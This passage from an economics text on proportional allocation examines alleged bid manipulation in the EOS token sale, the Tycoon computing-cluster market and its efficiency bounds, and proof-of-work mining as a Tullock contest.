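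Bidding in its own sale may still cost the seller money. If outsiders would have brought the total to 10,000 ether anyway, the seller's 2,000 only displaces 2,000 of theirs, and the seller gets tokens it could have sold instead of that income. Bidding pays when buyers don't react, or when a high price convinces them that the tokens are valuable and brings in more money. The rest of the tokens always sell in a proportional sale, whereas a seller who bids in a single-item auction risks winning and being left with the item.

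Block.one knew that buyers worried about this. A reader's comment below its 2017 announcement quotes a promise from the company's website that it would not buy tokens by any means during the sale, pay dividends or buy back its own shares. But the purchase agreement allowed employees, consultants and shareholders to buy tokens on the same terms as everyone else.

In 2021 John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin who leads the forensic analysis firm Integra FEC, published a study of the sale. He identified 21 accounts that repeatedly made large purchases and sold the tokens on an exchange less than an hour later. The purchases came to 1.206 million ether, or $814.6 million, about a fifth of the amount raised. Bloomberg's *Biggest Crypto Coin Sale Fueled by Pump Scheme, Research Says* describes how ether moved from an exchange to specially created accounts, which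 used it to buy tokens in the sale, sold those tokens for ether, typically within 40 minutes, and then bought more. Griffin flagged only accounts that had put at least $15 million into the sale, whereas a typical buyer's account spent under $10,000.

Griffin argues that this raised the price and created a false impression of demand, but did not identify the owners of the accounts and does not accuse Block.one or any named person of wrongdoing. Nobody has established whether the money came from outsiders, in which case Block.one really received it, or from the proceeds of the sale, in which case the $4 billion total counts some ether twice.

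The innocent explanation is arbitrage, with traders buying tokens in the sale and reselling them at a higher price on exchanges. A May 2018 post on GitHub described such an opportunity and said that tokens were consistently cheaper in the sale. In theory, if ten traders can all resell at the same price, the equilibrium price in the sale is 10% below the resale price.

Griffin replied that buying in the sale and selling on the exchange lost money almost twice as often as it made money. Arbitrage could still produce that pattern, because a few large gains can outweigh many small losses, and traders who had to commit before they knew the price would sometimes overpay. But Griffin also reported that the accounts lost money overall, and argued that sophisticated traders would not keep losing money without an offsetting source of profit. Two outside readers consulted by Bloomberg, a law professor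 and a market analyst, found the study persuasive. A person close to Block.one objected that selling the tokens would have pushed the price back down. Griffin answered that the number of tokens in each period was fixed, so extra buying raised the sale price directly, while the accounts could sell slowly on a liquid exchange.

Block.one's *Response to Paper on EOS ERC-20 Token Sale* denies taking part in or knowing of any collusion, and says Griffin misunderstood arbitrage and ignored public price data. The company also cites a review by the law firm Clifford Chance, finished in July 2021, which found no evidence that Block.one had bought tokens itself or through others. The only wallets examined were those whose addresses Block.one supplied, and the review did not cover purchases by staff and shareholders with their own money. Clifford Chance says its review of the company's documents went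 much further than the wallets.

Two legal cases against Block.one did not settle the question. The SEC fined it $24 million for failing to register the sale, and Block.one neither admitted nor denied the findings. It also paid $27.5 million to settle a lawsuit by token holders that it called meritless. I think manipulation explains the trades better than ordinary arbitrage does, but the evidence does not show who made them or why.

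### Computing clusters

*Tycoon*, by Lai, Rasmusson and colleagues, describes a prototype market for computing, built at HP Labs, that ran on 22 machines in Palo Alto and Bristol. Each machine ran its own auction for processor time, and users paid in credits. A user deposited a balance on a machine and chose how long it should last, and the bid was the balance divided by that time. Someone who deposited 90 credits for 1,000 seconds would get three quarters of the processor time if the only rival had deposited 30 credits for the same period.

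The machine recalculated the shares every ten seconds. Unlike the Kelly mechanism, it charged only for what people used, so a user who used half of its share paid half of its bid. Users did not have to bid again each time they started a program, a requirement that Lai and colleagues saw as the main nuisance of earlier computing markets. The system could reallocate the whole cluster in under 30 seconds, and running a typical task on it added less than 5% overhead. These tests show that the rule can run every few seconds with little overhead, but they don't show how well it matched machines to needs.

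Lai and colleagues acknowledge that honest bidding is not best for everyone under the rule, since a user alone on a machine should bid as little as possible. They also say, incorrectly, that a user with rivals should bid its full valuation. If credits are worth keeping, a user who bids its full valuation can never make a profit, and one with a linear valuation should never bid more than a quarter of it.

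*A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters*, by Feldman, Lai and Zhang, studies what happens if users have no other use for credits like Tycoon's. Each user divides a fixed budget among many machines, and every machine applies the proportional rule. Leftover money is worth nothing, so users spend their whole budgets. In the paper's simulations, users repeatedly chose the best reply to one another's bids, and the bids settled within five rounds.

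| Measure | What it compares | Simulated | Worst case in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Total value with the best possible | At least 0.90 | Falls with the number of users m, roughly as 1/√m |
| Utility uniformity | The worst-off user's value with the best-off user's | At least 0.65 | 1/m |
| Envy-freeness | A user's value for its own share with its value for anyone else's | At least 0.97 | About 0.83 |

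The worst case for efficiency is much lower than the Kelly mechanism's 75%, as an example with 100 users and ten machines shows. Ten specialists each need one particular machine, different for each specialist, and value it at 1. The other 90 users value any machine at 0.1. Everyone has one credit. The specialists spend theirs on the machines they need and the others spread theirs evenly, so each machine receives one credit from its specialist and nine from the others. Each specialist therefore gets a tenth of its machine, and the total value is 1.9 out of a possible 10.

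If users could keep unspent credits as money, the crowd would hardly bid, each specialist would get about 90% of its machine, and total value would be about 9.1. When people cannot spend their budget elsewhere, those with weak needs have no incentive to stay out of the bidding. This problem was less severe with Russian vouchers because owners could sell them.

The simulations gave every user the same budget and the same total value for the whole cluster, so they left out users with much more money or much greater needs than others. The results support Feldman and colleagues' view that the worst case is too pessimistic for typical users, but the markets were simulated and the researchers chose the users' values. When Lai and colleagues built Tycoon, they knew of no computing market in regular operation.

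### Mining as a lottery

Block.one described its sale as a way to mimic mining without using electricity. In proof-of-work mining, the method behind Bitcoin, computers repeatedly guess at the solution to a puzzle, and the first to solve it adds a block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects a reward. A miner with 10% of the computing power makes 10% of the guesses and wins about 10% of the time. Miners pay for machines and electricity whether or not they win, so mining is a Tullock contest in which computing power is the bid.

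Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, use this model to explain why a currency that was meant to be decentralised has such concentrated mining. If all miners have the same costs, they all invest equally. Small differences in cost change this a great deal. Take the reward as 1, and let miner i pay c_i per unit of computing power. With Q for the total power, the equilibrium condition for anyone who takes part is c_i × Q = 1 − x_i, where x_i is the miner's share. An active miner has a share above zero, so Q must be less than 1/c_i. Any other miner j then has a share of at least

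1 − c_j / c_i

A miner whose costs are 20% lower than those of an active rival therefore has at least 20% of the total computing power, however many other miners there are. The table gives the equilibrium for one miner with a cost of 0.8 and various numbers of rivals, each with a cost of 1.

| Rivals | Cheaper miner's share | Each rival's share | Total spending, as a fraction of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
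| 1 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 49% |
| 9 | 26.5% | 8.2% | 87% |
| 99 | 20.6% | 0.8% | 95% |

With 99 rivals, a 20% cost advantage gives one miner about 26 times as much computing power as each of the others. A miner with half the costs of an active rival would have at least half of the total computing power, enough to threaten control of the ledger. Arnosti and Weinberg also consider rewards that rise more than proportionally with size. If a miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power raised to the power 1.2, a miner twice as large as its only rival wins 70% of the time instead of 67%. This extra advantage for larger miners pushes mining further towards a few large firms.

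The model offers a plausible reason for the concentration, but testing it would require the miners' costs, which outsiders cannot see. Public data can also mislead, because many small miners join pools that share rewards. We would expect such pooling from Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's theorem on block rewards, since risk-averse miners gain by pooling even under an exactly proportional rule.

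In auction theory, the best allocation gives everything to the bidder who values it most, which in mining is the miner with the lowest costs. Bitcoin's users want the work spread out so that nobody can control the ledger, so they benefit from the small miners' shares, which are a loss in the theory. Miners' spending is also a cost to society, because it goes to electricity and machines, whereas buyers' money in a token sale goes to the seller. In return, society gets a ledger that is expensive to attack.
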